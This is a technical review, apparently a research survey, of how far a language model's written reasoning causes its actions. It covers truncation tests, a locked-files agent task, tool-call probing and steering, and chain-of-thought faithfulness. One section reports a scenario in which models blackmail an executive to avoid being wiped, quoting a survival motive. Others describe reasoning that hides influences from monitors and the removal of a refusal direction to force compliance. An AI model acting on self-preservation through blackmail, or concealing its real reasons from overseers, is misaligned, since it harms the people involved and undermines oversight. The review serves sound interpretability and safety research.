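- **Paraphrase:** another model reworded the beginning, and the original model continued.

The last two columns of the table show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over all positions of the cut or the mistake.

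| Test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, algebra | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA, logic | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| ARC Easy, school science | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model relied on its reasoning for algebra questions but hardly at all for easy science questions. On logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so reasoning can influence a model's answers without improving them much. Filler text never raised accuracy, which suggests that the benefit didn't come from extra tokens alone. It probably didn't come from a code hidden in the wording either, since paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same on almost every test.

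Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues had no independent record of how the model reached its answers, so each edit could rule out only one way the reasoning might be unfaithful.

### The locked files

An agent's environment can provide a better check, because a program can work out which actions are right. *Computation, Not Memory* introduced a task in which an agent must archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked one, and leave report.txt locked at the end. The agent starts with a list showing whether each file is locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches a random file between locked and unlocked. The agent learns which file changed, but not whether it is now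 locked. If beta.log starts out locked, the first notice that it changed means it is unlocked, and a second means it is locked again. The agent can work this out from its history, which always stays in its context, or use one of its eight turns to check the file.

The table shows the percentage of attempts to move or delete a file that broke the rule. The "notes" are the short replies the agent writes after its reasoning. The longer episodes have sixteen turns and seven switches.

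| Model | No reasoning | New reasoning, nothing kept | New reasoning, notes kept | New reasoning, all text kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, longer episodes | 28.5 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.2 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

Writing new reasoning at each step prevented most violations, even when the researchers deleted all the earlier reasoning. Keeping the earlier reasoning made little difference in short episodes but lowered the violation rate by another 2.8 percentage points in longer ones. The agents that reasoned were not simply more cautious, since Qwen3-8B completed about three-quarters of its tasks with reasoning and 44% without. The violation rate also fell with reasoning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

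When the agent without reasoning moved a locked log file, its context usually showed that the file was locked. In 106 of Qwen3-8B's 112 violations involving log files, it moved a file whose last displayed status was "locked" and whose lock had not switched since, so losing count of the switches was rarely the problem.

Earlier reasoning can partly replace new reasoning. Each model repeated 400 saved decisions without writing new reasoning. With all the earlier text restored, Qwen3-8B broke the rule 5 times instead of 21, and Qwen3.5-9B broke it 5 times instead of 39. But Qwen3.5-9B improved partly because it did less. It correctly moved 24 files, compared with 67 when it wrote new reasoning and had none of its earlier text.

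### Notes that go out of date

A note the agent keeps can later become false. The researchers collected 75 situations per model in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked. They then compared its next command with and without an announcement that the file's lock had just switched. The table shows how often the agent moved the file, which always breaks the rule after the switch.

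| Agent | Qwen3-8B, no switch | Qwen3-8B, switch | Qwen3.5-9B, no switch | Qwen3.5-9B, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, no notes | 10 | 10 | 32 | 20 |
| No reasoning, notes kept | 36 | 31 | 33 | 17 |
| New reasoning, no notes | 36 | 19 | 46 | 13 |
| New reasoning, notes kept | 52 | 21 | 40 | 1 |

Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B hardly reacted to the switch. Its outdated note increased the number of times it moved the newly locked file from 10 to 31. New reasoning made both models respond much more strongly to the switch.

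One of the researchers read the 21 cases in which Qwen3-8B reasoned, had its notes and still moved the locked file. In every case, the same file had switched before and the reasoning concluded that it was unlocked. The model seems to have confused the two events. When the researchers labelled each announcement with its position in the episode and reran the test, these errors fell from 26 to 13. The reasoning in such cases is wrong, but a person reading it could have predicted the violation.

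### Replacing and swapping the reasoning

To find out which property of the reasoning helps, the researchers took 400 saved situations per model and changed only the text just before the command.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B, violations | Qwen3.5-9B, violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 attempts (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| As many dots as the reasoning has tokens | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
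| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| A correct table of all locks and locations | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The agent's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The most surprising failure came from giving Qwen3-8B the correct table. The model checked files 18 times instead of 155 and moved them 148 times instead of 79, often moving a file that the table listed as locked. Its violation rate fell, but its total number of violations rose. Knowing the state was not enough, because the agent's own reasoning also applies the rule to that state and picks a command.

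The researchers then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether a certain log file was locked at the start, and gave the agent the reasoning it had written for the other history in the pair. With reasoning from the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, although it never did so with the reasoning it had written for the locked version. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs. The agents moved the file about as often when it really was unlocked (45 and 41 pairs). When the reasoning stayed the same, changing the history changed whether the agent moved the file in at most two pairs.

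When the lock had switched once since the start, the result held for Qwen3-8B, but the swap had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B. That model rarely moved the file after reasoning about either version, so swapping one text for the other could change little.

In a narrower edit, the researchers left the agent's own reasoning in place and reversed only its direct statements about the lock, such as "beta.log is locked". This changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair. In one edited text, Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning listed alpha.log as "unlocked (don't touch)", and the agent left the file alone. The command apparently follows the plan at the end of the reasoning rather than the facts that are supposed to support the plan. Once an agent has written which file it will move, it has little left to decide, so the swap is better evidence about the step from plan to command than about how the agent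 arrived at the plan.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. When they inserted part of the reasoning from a different decision and made the model move immediately, the move followed the inserted text.

### False premises that leave the answer unchanged

Other edits have much less effect. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, reversed the first step of an agent's reasoning, let the agent continue from there, and had another model judge whether the final answer stayed the same. The agent, based on GPT-4o, answered questions and had no environment to act in. Its answer stayed the same for 92% of general-knowledge questions, 96% of science questions and 20% of mathematics questions. In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that humans do not cause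 global warming, but gave almost exactly its original answer.

These percentages are rough. The paper describes a set of 500 questions but reports an audit of 30 reasoning texts, which is too few to produce all three figures. A rate of 96% requires at least 23 texts, and 92% requires at least 12 more. Still, the difference between facts and mathematics is large enough that it is probably real.

Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning is mostly theatre, but the paper also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its usual answer. If an agent writes "that premise is wrong, because emissions have raised temperatures" and then answers accordingly, its answer agrees with what it finally wrote, so it has not ignored its text. To test whether the agent ignores its text, Khanzadeh would have had to demand an answer right after the false step.

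von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, treat the same kind of recovery as a strength. They interrupted nine open models partway through correct solutions and inserted random characters, encyclopedia text, wrong steps or invented facts. The models then continued, and in most cases they still reached the right answer. Larger models recovered more often, and early edits did more damage. All the problems were ones that every model had already solved, which makes recovery more likely.

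However, inserting noise or errors could more than triple the length of the reasoning, as models wrote phrases such as "wait" and checked their work. If a model ignored its reasoning text, an edit to that text should not make it write more. An edit can therefore have a large effect on the reasoning even when the answer stays the same.

Paraphrasing did the opposite, shortening the reasoning and lowering accuracy. Lanham and colleagues had found that rewording caused almost no loss of accuracy, but their model typically wrote about four sentences, while these models write long texts full of hesitation. The paraphrases removed many expressions of doubt that had led the models to check their work, so the models corrected themselves less.

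### Stopping a robot partway through its rationale

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, applied truncation to a robot arm that writes embodied chain-of-thought rationales. They forced an action Aᵢ after the first i parts of the rationale and compared it with the action A that the robot chose after the complete text. Their measure of action faithfulness is the sum of the differences in each component of the movement:

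AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁.

A large value means the later parts of the text changed the movement. The value was notably low when the robot wrote nothing, so its action without a rationale was already close to its action with one. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the model having started as a robot model that acted without rationales.

The measure has two weaknesses. First, the size of a change in the action doesn't show how much it affects the task. A difference of a few millimetres may not matter, while releasing an object too early changes only one component of the action and ruins the attempt. Second, a robot that has never had to act after half a rationale may move oddly because the format is unfamiliar, which would look like dependence on the missing half.

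*Fast ECoT* reuses text from the previous step, mainly to save time, so it is also a mild test of outdated rationales. On average, only 8.4% of the written plan changes from one step to the next. An old plan to pick up a banana is still correct while the arm approaches it, unlike an old note about a lock that has since switched. With reused text, success in simulation rose from 70.3% to 80.0%. The fastest version acted without waiting for the latest text. Its action faithfulness was generally lower, but its success rate was still 77.5%.

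### Whether a stated motive matters

Some rationales state a motive as well as a plan. In Anthropic's 2025 "agentic misalignment" scenario, a model is in charge of a company's email. The emails it reads show that an executive called Kyle will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair, and their reasoning can include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". A reader would naturally take that sentence as the reason for the blackmail.

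To test this, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, collected 20 reasoning texts that led to blackmail from each of four models. They removed one sentence at a time, let the model write on from that point 100 times, and sorted the outcomes into six types, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. If p is the distribution of outcomes with the sentence and p′ the distribution without it, the sentence's importance is

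D = Σ p′(x) · log( p′(x) / p(x) ),

where the sum runs over the outcomes x. The value is zero if removing the sentence changes nothing.

After an idea is removed from a rationale, the model often writes it again a few sentences later, which would hide the effect of removing it. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer came back, and they call the number of attempts this takes the idea's resilience. They then calculated the idea's importance from the continuations in which it did not reappear.

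Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts, and their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. If there were just two outcomes, a change in the blackmail rate from 50% to 53% would have an importance of about 0.002. Sentences that proposed a plan, such as emailing Kyle about the affair, mattered more.

This is better evidence about reasons than the edits to the lock statements, because the model had to form its plan again without the stated motive. In the lock edits, the plan was already complete when the researchers changed the facts. The result still does not show that self-preservation plays no part, since the emails about the 5 p.m. wipe remain and may influence the model without any sentence about survival. Macar and colleagues do not regard the finding as definitive. Removing the planned wipe from the emails would test the motive more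 directly.

The researchers also tried to prevent blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other options. Sentences that they wrote, or took from other models or contexts, had almost no effect. Sentences that the same model produced at that exact point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

A language model's next word depends only on the text so far, so a sentence has the same effect whoever wrote it. The difference must come from the sentences' content and how well they fit the surrounding text. A sentence that continues the current train of thought is more likely to change the plan than a general remark about ethics. Edits that a model would never write can therefore understate how much its reasoning affects its actions.

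### Influence without disclosure

Reasoning can also be influenced by something it never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model exam questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 texts in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then moved growing portions of each text to a prompt with no hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. The hint had apparently biased many small choices, including when to reconsider, as the word "Wait" was 30% less common in the hinted reasoning.

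Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, compared several tests on hinted questions. A common test counts reasoning as unfaithful if a hint changes the answer and the text does not mention the hint. At least 80% of the texts failed this test. The researchers then replaced the failed texts with dots, which changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, with a maximum of 60%. Reasoning can therefore affect the answer even when it is incomplete as an explanation. This is a problem for someone monitoring an agent, because the reasoning that leads to an action may not mention what influenced it.

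### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Task | Change to the text | Can the model write more? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Computation, Not Memory* | Locked files | Reasoning for a history with one different lock | No | Action mostly follows the new text |
| Okcu and colleagues | Grid world | Reasoning from another decision | No | Action follows the new text |
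| Khanzadeh | Questions | First step reversed | Yes | Facts stay the same, mathematics often changes |
| von Recum and colleagues | Problems the models can solve | Noise, errors or false facts | Yes | Answer usually stays the same |
| Macar and colleagues | Company email | Foreign or resampled sentences | Yes | Little effect from foreign sentences, more from resampled ones |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether the model could keep writing after the edit. It followed the inserted text when it had to act at once, but often corrected the error when it could continue. The model must also tend to check its own reasoning. When Lanham and colleagues let their older model continue after a mistake, its answers changed even more often than when they cut its rationale short, though some of those changes may be ordinary variation between samples.

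The effect of editing the rationale also depends on whether the model already knows the answer. Khanzadeh's agent kept its answers to factual questions, and Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning had less influence on easier sums. But an agent that must act immediately can still be misled despite what it knows. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in only 4 of the 114 pairs without reasoning, but in 43 with the swapped reasoning.

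The need for serial computation is harder to separate from missing knowledge, because mathematics needs intermediate results and is also where a model is least likely to know the answer in advance. Questions about obscure facts would help separate the two, since they need no calculation but the model cannot answer them from memory. If a false premise changed those answers as often as it changes mathematical ones, missing knowledge would explain the pattern better than serial computation. The locked files already suggest that computation is not the only factor, because reasoning also prevented violations that required no counting of switches.

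How far the edit departs from the model's own writing also seems to matter. Reasoning for a history with one different lock reads almost exactly like the agent's own, while a reversed premise about the climate does not and also contradicts much of what the model has learned.

Prompt length is the least certain explanation. The locked-file prompts were short, averaging roughly 400 to 900 tokens in one of the experiments. Liu and colleagues, whose agents stuck more firmly to their direct actions as training went on, suspected that long inputs draw attention away from the rationale. But well-fitting sentences had large effects even in the blackmail prompt, which contains eleven emails. None of these studies varied prompt length while keeping the task and the edit the same.

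### When the choice becomes stable

The position of an edit also matters, because an agent may settle on its action before it finishes writing its rationale. Okcu and colleagues stopped their grid-world agent at many points in its reasoning and measured how likely it was to choose each of the four moves. The move it would eventually make had an average probability of 35% in the first tenth of the text, not far above the 25% expected by chance, and 92% in the final quarter. The agent's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the text.

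Editing the second half would therefore often leave the move unchanged, even if the first half had decided it. The agent was also slow to state its choice. In the 753 decisions where the researchers could identify where the text explicitly committed to a move, the forced choice had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. For several hundred words, the agent would still have seemed undecided to a reader.

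## Decisions that can be read inside the model before the reasoning

Okcu and colleagues had to interrupt their grid-world agent's text to find out when it settled on a move. Researchers who can inspect a network's activations can check earlier, at the end of the prompt, before the agent writes anything. If the action is already fixed at that point, the rationale that follows can only justify it after the fact.

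### Probes and steering

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of a few thousand numbers, called an activation. A probe is a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from that list. To predict whether an agent will call a tool, researchers record the activation x at a fixed position in many runs and note which runs ended in a tool call. They then fit a logistic regression,

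p = σ(w · x), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

Training sets the weights w so that p, the estimated probability of a tool call, is high for runs with a call and low for the others. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a random run with a tool call gets a higher p than a random run without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so researchers also change the activations and watch what happens. This is called steering. If μ₊ is the average activation in runs with a tool call and μ₋ the average in runs without one, the steering vector is

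v = μ₊ − μ₋,

and the researchers replace the activation h with

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away from calling one. At α = 1, the average activation for cases without a tool call shifts exactly to the average for cases with one.

### Tool calls

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied both methods to two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models received a request and a list of tools, wrote their reasoning, and then either called a tool or did not. Some requests came from When2Call, a benchmark where the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or state that no tool fits. The others came from another benchmark, BFCL, and the list of tools for each either included a suitable one or did not.

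The probes reached an AUROC above 0.90 before the first word of reasoning in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Their performance dipped when the reasoning was about 5% complete and was almost perfect by the end. Their predictions before the reasoning matched their predictions at the end more than 80% of the time.

The researchers then steered 100 new cases in each direction. The table shows how many decisions changed at the strongest setting, α = 12 (α = 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL).

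| Model | Benchmark | Pushed away from a tool call | Pushed towards a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the overall range as 7% to 79%. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect is specific to the direction.

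The written reasoning often supported the choice that steering imposed. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music, but with steering, it reasoned that the request must be about the volume and set it to 100. Two AI judges classified how steering had changed each piece of reasoning. They agreed on 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, the model justified the call by inventing facts, values or user wishes, and in the other five it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it.

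When steered away from using a tool, the models more often hesitated. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally searched at once. With steering, it reasoned at length about whether it needed to add a state to the city name, then asked the user for more details.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment that steered the choice between tools. The researchers averaged the activations from two or three example requests per tool and used the difference between two tools' averages as the steering vector. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this switched the call to the target tool in 56% to 78% of 210 pairs of tools. Random vectors switched at most three pairs. Steering never worked for near-synonyms such as "send_email" and "send_message". The replies in these tests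 began directly with the tool's name, so the results apply to choices made without a rationale and don't show whether a rationale would have changed them.

### Easy answers and hard ones

The same methods work on answers to questions. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. For questions the models had answered correctly, they also replaced the reasoning with dots or with a version edited to imply the opposite answer. The table gives averages over the five models, calculated from the paper's results.

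| Questions | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms in a sentence | 0.996 | 1.2 points | 7% | 68% |
| Acceptable behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 points | 1% | 18% |
| Plausible sports events | 0.910 | 9.4 points | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 points | 6% | 32% |

The answer was easiest to predict before the reasoning where reasoning added nothing to accuracy, and hardest in logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. For anachronisms (the first row), the probes could predict the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning, and the models hardly needed the reasoning to give it. Wrong reasoning still overturned two-thirds of the answers, so a model can have an answer early without being committed to it.

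Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than steering in random directions at right angles to it. The random steering still changed up to about half of the answers, as one would expect if it disturbed the model enough to make it guess. Some steered texts invented a premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and others drew the wrong conclusion from true premises. In a random sample of 200 steered texts, an AI judge found both faults in 108, which looks more like damaged reasoning than a skilful defence of a fixed answer.

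Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. As each model reasoned, they tried to predict its final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to its activations so far, forced it to answer immediately, and had another model, the monitor, read only the text and report an answer if the text had indicated one. An ordinary probe on a single token did little better than chance throughout the reasoning, so they used one that learns which tokens to weigh most heavily.

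On MMLU, where most questions require only recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions take several steps, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the answer is available inside the model long before it can be read from the text. They measured this as the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement.

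| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap was smaller on hard questions but did not disappear. The model's ability matters as well as the question's difficulty, since on the same MMLU questions, the answers of larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family were easier to read early.

"Performative" may be too strong a word for some of these texts. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident from the first step, but DeepSeek-R1 still went through all four options three times. The repeated checking added nothing here, but it could catch an error on another question. Changes of mind in the text were also partly genuine. Steps that reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realization made up 2.0% of all steps when the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout, and 4.5%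 otherwise. Boppana and colleagues found that neither these steps nor shifts in the probe's reading consistently came first.

### Refusals that depend on the reasoning

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that the chain of thought clearly shapes whether a model refuses a request. They gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, a model wrote five separate chains of thought, then five final responses after each one. A scoring program rated every response from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance.

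If the model decides before it reasons, responses to the same request should vary no more across chains of thought than within one. For example, if all responses after one chain score 0 and all responses after another score 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 across all responses and zero within each chain, so the chain accounts for all of the variation. In all four models, fixing the chain of thought greatly reduced the variation. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003.

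This result alone could mean little, because a chain of thought that ends with "I must refuse" already contains the decision. For requests where the outcome had depended heavily on the chain, Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore also kept only the beginning of the text and let the model write the rest ten times. In a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the first sentence often determined the outcome. When asked about identity theft, the model complied almost every time after a sentence that began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might", and refused all 15 times after one that began "someone is asking me how". In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually.

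These results limit what any probe before the reasoning can show. The model's activations at the end of the prompt are the same each time it gets the same request, because it has not yet chosen any words. A probe at that point therefore gives the same reading whether the run ends in refusal or compliance. It can estimate how likely each outcome is, but when the outcome varies between runs, the model has not yet made a decision that the probe could detect.

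Many requests led to refusal in every run. The model may have decided in advance or reasoned its way to the same conclusion each time. Refusal also depends partly on activations, since removing a "refusal direction" from them made all four models comply more often. This worked less reliably than in models that do not reason first, and it typically cut scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

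### What an early probe may be reading

In the BFCL requests, a tool call is right when a suitable tool is on the list and wrong when none is. A probe could therefore predict most decisions by detecting whether a listed tool fits the request, which the model has to work out anyway. Wu and colleagues' results make this more plausible, because a sentence encoder (a small model given only the request, not the larger model's activations) identified the right tool about as well as their probe did.

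Models do not always call a tool when they need one, and sometimes call one when they don't. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) counted a tool as necessary if a model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. On arithmetic, the four models they tested made one of these two errors in 26.5% to 54.0% of cases. Separate probes could often detect whether a tool was necessary and whether the model would call one. At the last token in the late layers, the two probes' directions were nearly unrelated. So activations can contain information about the coming action besides the difficulty of the task, but Esakkiraja and colleagues' probes may not have isolated it. A fairer test would use only requests for which no tool fits, and measure how well the probe identifies the runs in which the model calls one anyway.

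The 80% agreement between early and late readings also does not rule out that the reasoning affects the decision. About 57% of the When2Call requests need a tool, so always guessing "tool" would be correct more than half the time. Where the readings disagree, the early probe may have been wrong, or the reasoning may have changed the decision. The early readings could match the late ones this often even if the model had not yet settled on a decision.

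Probes that read activations later in the text have a different problem, because they may detect the word about to appear rather than the model's final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used puzzles in which the model often names a wrong candidate before it reaches the right one. Just before Qwen3.5-4B wrote the first wrong name, a probe could identify that name 96.6% of the time, but a probe for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. The problem is not universal, since with Qwen3-8B on exam questions the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. Still, it makes the near-perfect readings at the end of Esakkiraja and colleagues' texts less impressive, because the tool call comes next. Their readings before the reasoning are less affected, because the texts printed in their paper open in much the same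 way whether or not a call follows.

According to *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a probe may decode an answer early that the model would not give at that point, or that later steps would change. Boppana and colleagues addressed the first doubt for MMLU by stopping the model early and forcing it to answer, and it gave the same answer that it eventually reached.

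### What steering leaves open

If pushing a model's activations along some direction changes its choice, that direction can influence the choice, but the model may not normally choose by moving its activations that way.

As Esakkiraja and colleagues' formula is written, setting α = 12 pushes an activation twelve times as far as the average difference between the two kinds of run, perhaps into a state the model never reaches by itself. Wu and colleagues used α = 0.7, well within the normal range. Their strongest results came from the last layer, where the push may only raise the score of the tool's name. But in the middle layers of the three models they examined closely, their vector switched more calls than a vector built only to raise that score, so it probably captures part of the choice itself.

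Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated their vector from activations before the reasoning, but added it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. The added vector could therefore have changed the reasoning, which could then have produced the tool call. In the "Baby Shark" case, the model misreads the request in its reasoning before it sets the volume, but this could happen whether the reasoning caused the call or only justified a decision already made. Cox and colleagues, who also steered the model throughout the text, acknowledge that their steering may have acted directly on the final answer.

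One comparison suggests that some of steering's effect passes through the reasoning text. At the strongest setting, Qwen3-4B changed 18% to 29% of its decisions with reasoning switched off, compared with 26% to 62% with it on. If the model had fully decided before reasoning, steering should work about as well without the reasoning. But reasoning also gives the steering vector more tokens to act on, which could explain the difference. A direct test would give the steered text to an unsteered model and see whether it makes the same decision. That seems likely in at least some cases, since swapped reasoning changed which files an agent moved in *Computation, Not Memory*.

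Steering may also work differently in models trained heavily to reason. In GPT-OSS-20B, Cox and colleagues found weaker early signals on three of their four tasks and almost no effect of steering, even for anachronisms, where the answer was easy to read. They suggest that such models rely more on what they write. Another possible explanation is the model's architecture, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. Esakkiraja and colleagues left the model out of their steering tests because they said this architecture needs a different technique.

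### Agents that act many times

Nearly all of this evidence concerns a single decision. One exception is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-OSS-20B had to cross a grid to reach a goal. A probe correctly predicted which of four moves the model would make next 41.5% of the time from its activations before reasoning, and 66.5% of the time after reasoning. The signal before reasoning is much weaker than the one for tool calls, and is consistent with the 35% that Okcu and colleagues measured when they forced the same model to move early in its text.

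For plans of five or more moves, by contrast, the probe recovered the whole sequence more often before the reasoning than after it, though at five moves it did so only 7.3% of the time. Reasoning seems to replace a rough picture of the route with a clearer choice of the next move. Changing the activations at a single layer had no effect on the agent's moves, so this experiment does not show that the agent used the information the probe could read.

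In a long task, a probe might be able to predict the agent's next action before the agent writes its latest rationale only because the agent wrote down its plan several steps earlier. To test for this, researchers could delete or replace the earlier rationales and check whether the probe can still predict the action.

A good experiment would start from situations in which the agent might or might not call a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) provides a benchmark that includes medium-difficulty tasks, which models sometimes complete without a tool, and some multi-step tasks. Researchers could save an agent's state partway through a multi-step task and run it 50 times from there. If it calls the tool in 25 runs, its activations before the reasoning cannot have determined the choice. If it calls the tool in all 50, they could replace the new rationale with one that argues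 for another plausible action and see whether the agent still calls the tool.

The probe would also need to be compared with a stronger baseline than random guessing. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), which studies agents in ALFWorld, tests its probe only on whole tasks held out from the probe's training, and compares it with a predictor that uses only the number of steps taken so far. A test of early decisions should add a predictor that uses the agent's context but not its activations. Any steering should be about as large as the natural difference between runs, and should stop before the agent starts to write. Finally, the researchers could block the final action's access to either the rationale or the rest of the context, as *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) does for answers to questions. This would measure how much of the early signal reaches the action without passing through the text.

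## Thinking between actions in deployed agents

Probing and steering require access to a model's activations, which customers of most commercial agents do not have. Customers can still control whether the agent writes between actions and, with some products, which parts of that writing it rereads later. Most published comparisons of these settings come from developers testing their own models.

### Keeping earlier reasoning

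M2, an open model that the Chinese company MiniMax released in October 2025, reasons before each action instead of only once at the start of a task. A MiniMax team member writes in *Aligning to What?* (2025) that the team adopted this design, called interleaved thinking, because the agent's performance had been inconsistent.

M2 is also meant to reread all its earlier reasoning. If r is the reasoning at a step, a the action and o the observation, then after two steps its context holds

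r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂ with retention, and a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂ without it.

The model writes new reasoning before its third action whether or not it can see its earlier reasoning. Many users were dropping the earlier reasoning by accident, because a widely used OpenAI interface had no way to send it back to the model. To persuade them to keep it, MiniMax (2025) published M2's scores with and without the earlier reasoning.

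| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, customer service | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp, facts that are hard to find online | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA, research with web tools | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench, web research | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software issues | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

MiniMax gives neither the number of runs nor a margin of error. The first two differences are probably too large to be due to chance. The last is 11 of 500 tasks, and two runs of the same agent could easily differ by that much.

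One possible reason for the pattern is that a software agent can recover much of its progress by rereading the code or rerunning the tests. A search agent can still see the web pages it read, but its reason for ruling out a candidate may exist only in its earlier reasoning. Nobody has tested this explanation on M2.

MiniMax's later technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), describes the same experiment and reports consistent gains from retention, but it gives no scores, so it can't confirm the earlier results. It lists deep search and software engineering among the tasks that gained most. Deep search fits the BrowseComp result, but software engineering had the smallest gain in the 2025 figures. The report also covers the newer M2.5 and M2.7, so the pattern may have changed between versions.

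M2.7 also did well on BrowseComp, scoring 77.8, without keeping its full history. Once a search had filled 30% of the maximum context, or about 58,000 tokens, the test procedure deleted all the agent's replies and tool results so that the search could continue. This gave the agent something like a fresh start, whereas dropping only the reasoning would have left it with a long list of unexplained actions.

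### A model trained to expect its own reasoning

M2 learned from trajectories that interleave reasoning with actions and observations. If someone deletes the earlier reasoning, the model must continue from a history unlike those in its training data, or like very few of them. Its score may fall because the input is unfamiliar, even if the deleted text contained nothing useful.

Write S(train, test) for an agent's score, with K for reasoning kept and D for reasoning dropped. MiniMax measured S(K, K) − S(K, D). To find out whether agents in general benefit from retention, one would compare two agents that had each trained for their own test condition, which gives S(K, K) − S(D, D). The two quantities are related by

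S(K, K) − S(K, D) = [S(K, K) − S(D, D)] + [S(D, D) − S(K, D)].

The last bracket is the drop in score caused by the mismatch between training and test. It should normally be positive, because an agent trained without its earlier reasoning ought to cope better without it. The measured difference therefore overstates the benefit of retention. For example, if an M2 trained without earlier reasoning scored 80 on τ²-Bench, retention would account for 7 of the 23 points and the mismatch for the other 16. MiniMax has not reported such a score, so the real split is unknown.

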